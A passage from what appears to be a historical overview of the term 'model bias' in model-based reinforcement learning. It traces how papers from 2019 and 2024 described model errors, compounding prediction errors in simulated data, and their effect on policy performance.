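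### Later uses of the term

By the end of the 2010s, researchers could use "model bias" in an abstract without defining it. Vuong and Tran (2019) wrote that existing model-based methods were vulnerable to model bias, which led to poor generalization and worse asymptotic performance (the level a learner reaches after a very large amount of training) than model-free methods. Their remedy, like PILCO's, was to learn a model that estimates its own uncertainty and use it to optimize the policy.

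Their complaint goes beyond the shortage of data that Deisenroth and Rasmussen had emphasized, which should matter less as learning goes on. If a model-based learner is still behind after long training, its model may have the wrong form, or the learner may never have visited the places where the model is wrong. Both possibilities were familiar in the 1990s. Refitting could not repair the pendulum equation, and a robot never discovers its model's pessimistic errors.

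Janner, Fu and colleagues used a related expression in the same year in *When to Trust Your Model*, which weighs the ease of generating data with a model against "the bias of model-generated data". Here the bias is in the simulated experience from which the policy learns. Prediction errors build up from step to step, so the same model produces worse training data the longer the simulation runs.

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) returned to plainer language, warning that "model errors can lead to faulty conclusions" that severely harm an agent's performance, and treated model accuracy as critical. This agrees with the broad 1997 warning that a robot should not simply trust what it has learned. It does not settle Atkeson's more specific point, because a model error can ruin a policy whether the planner exploited the error or encountered it by chance.
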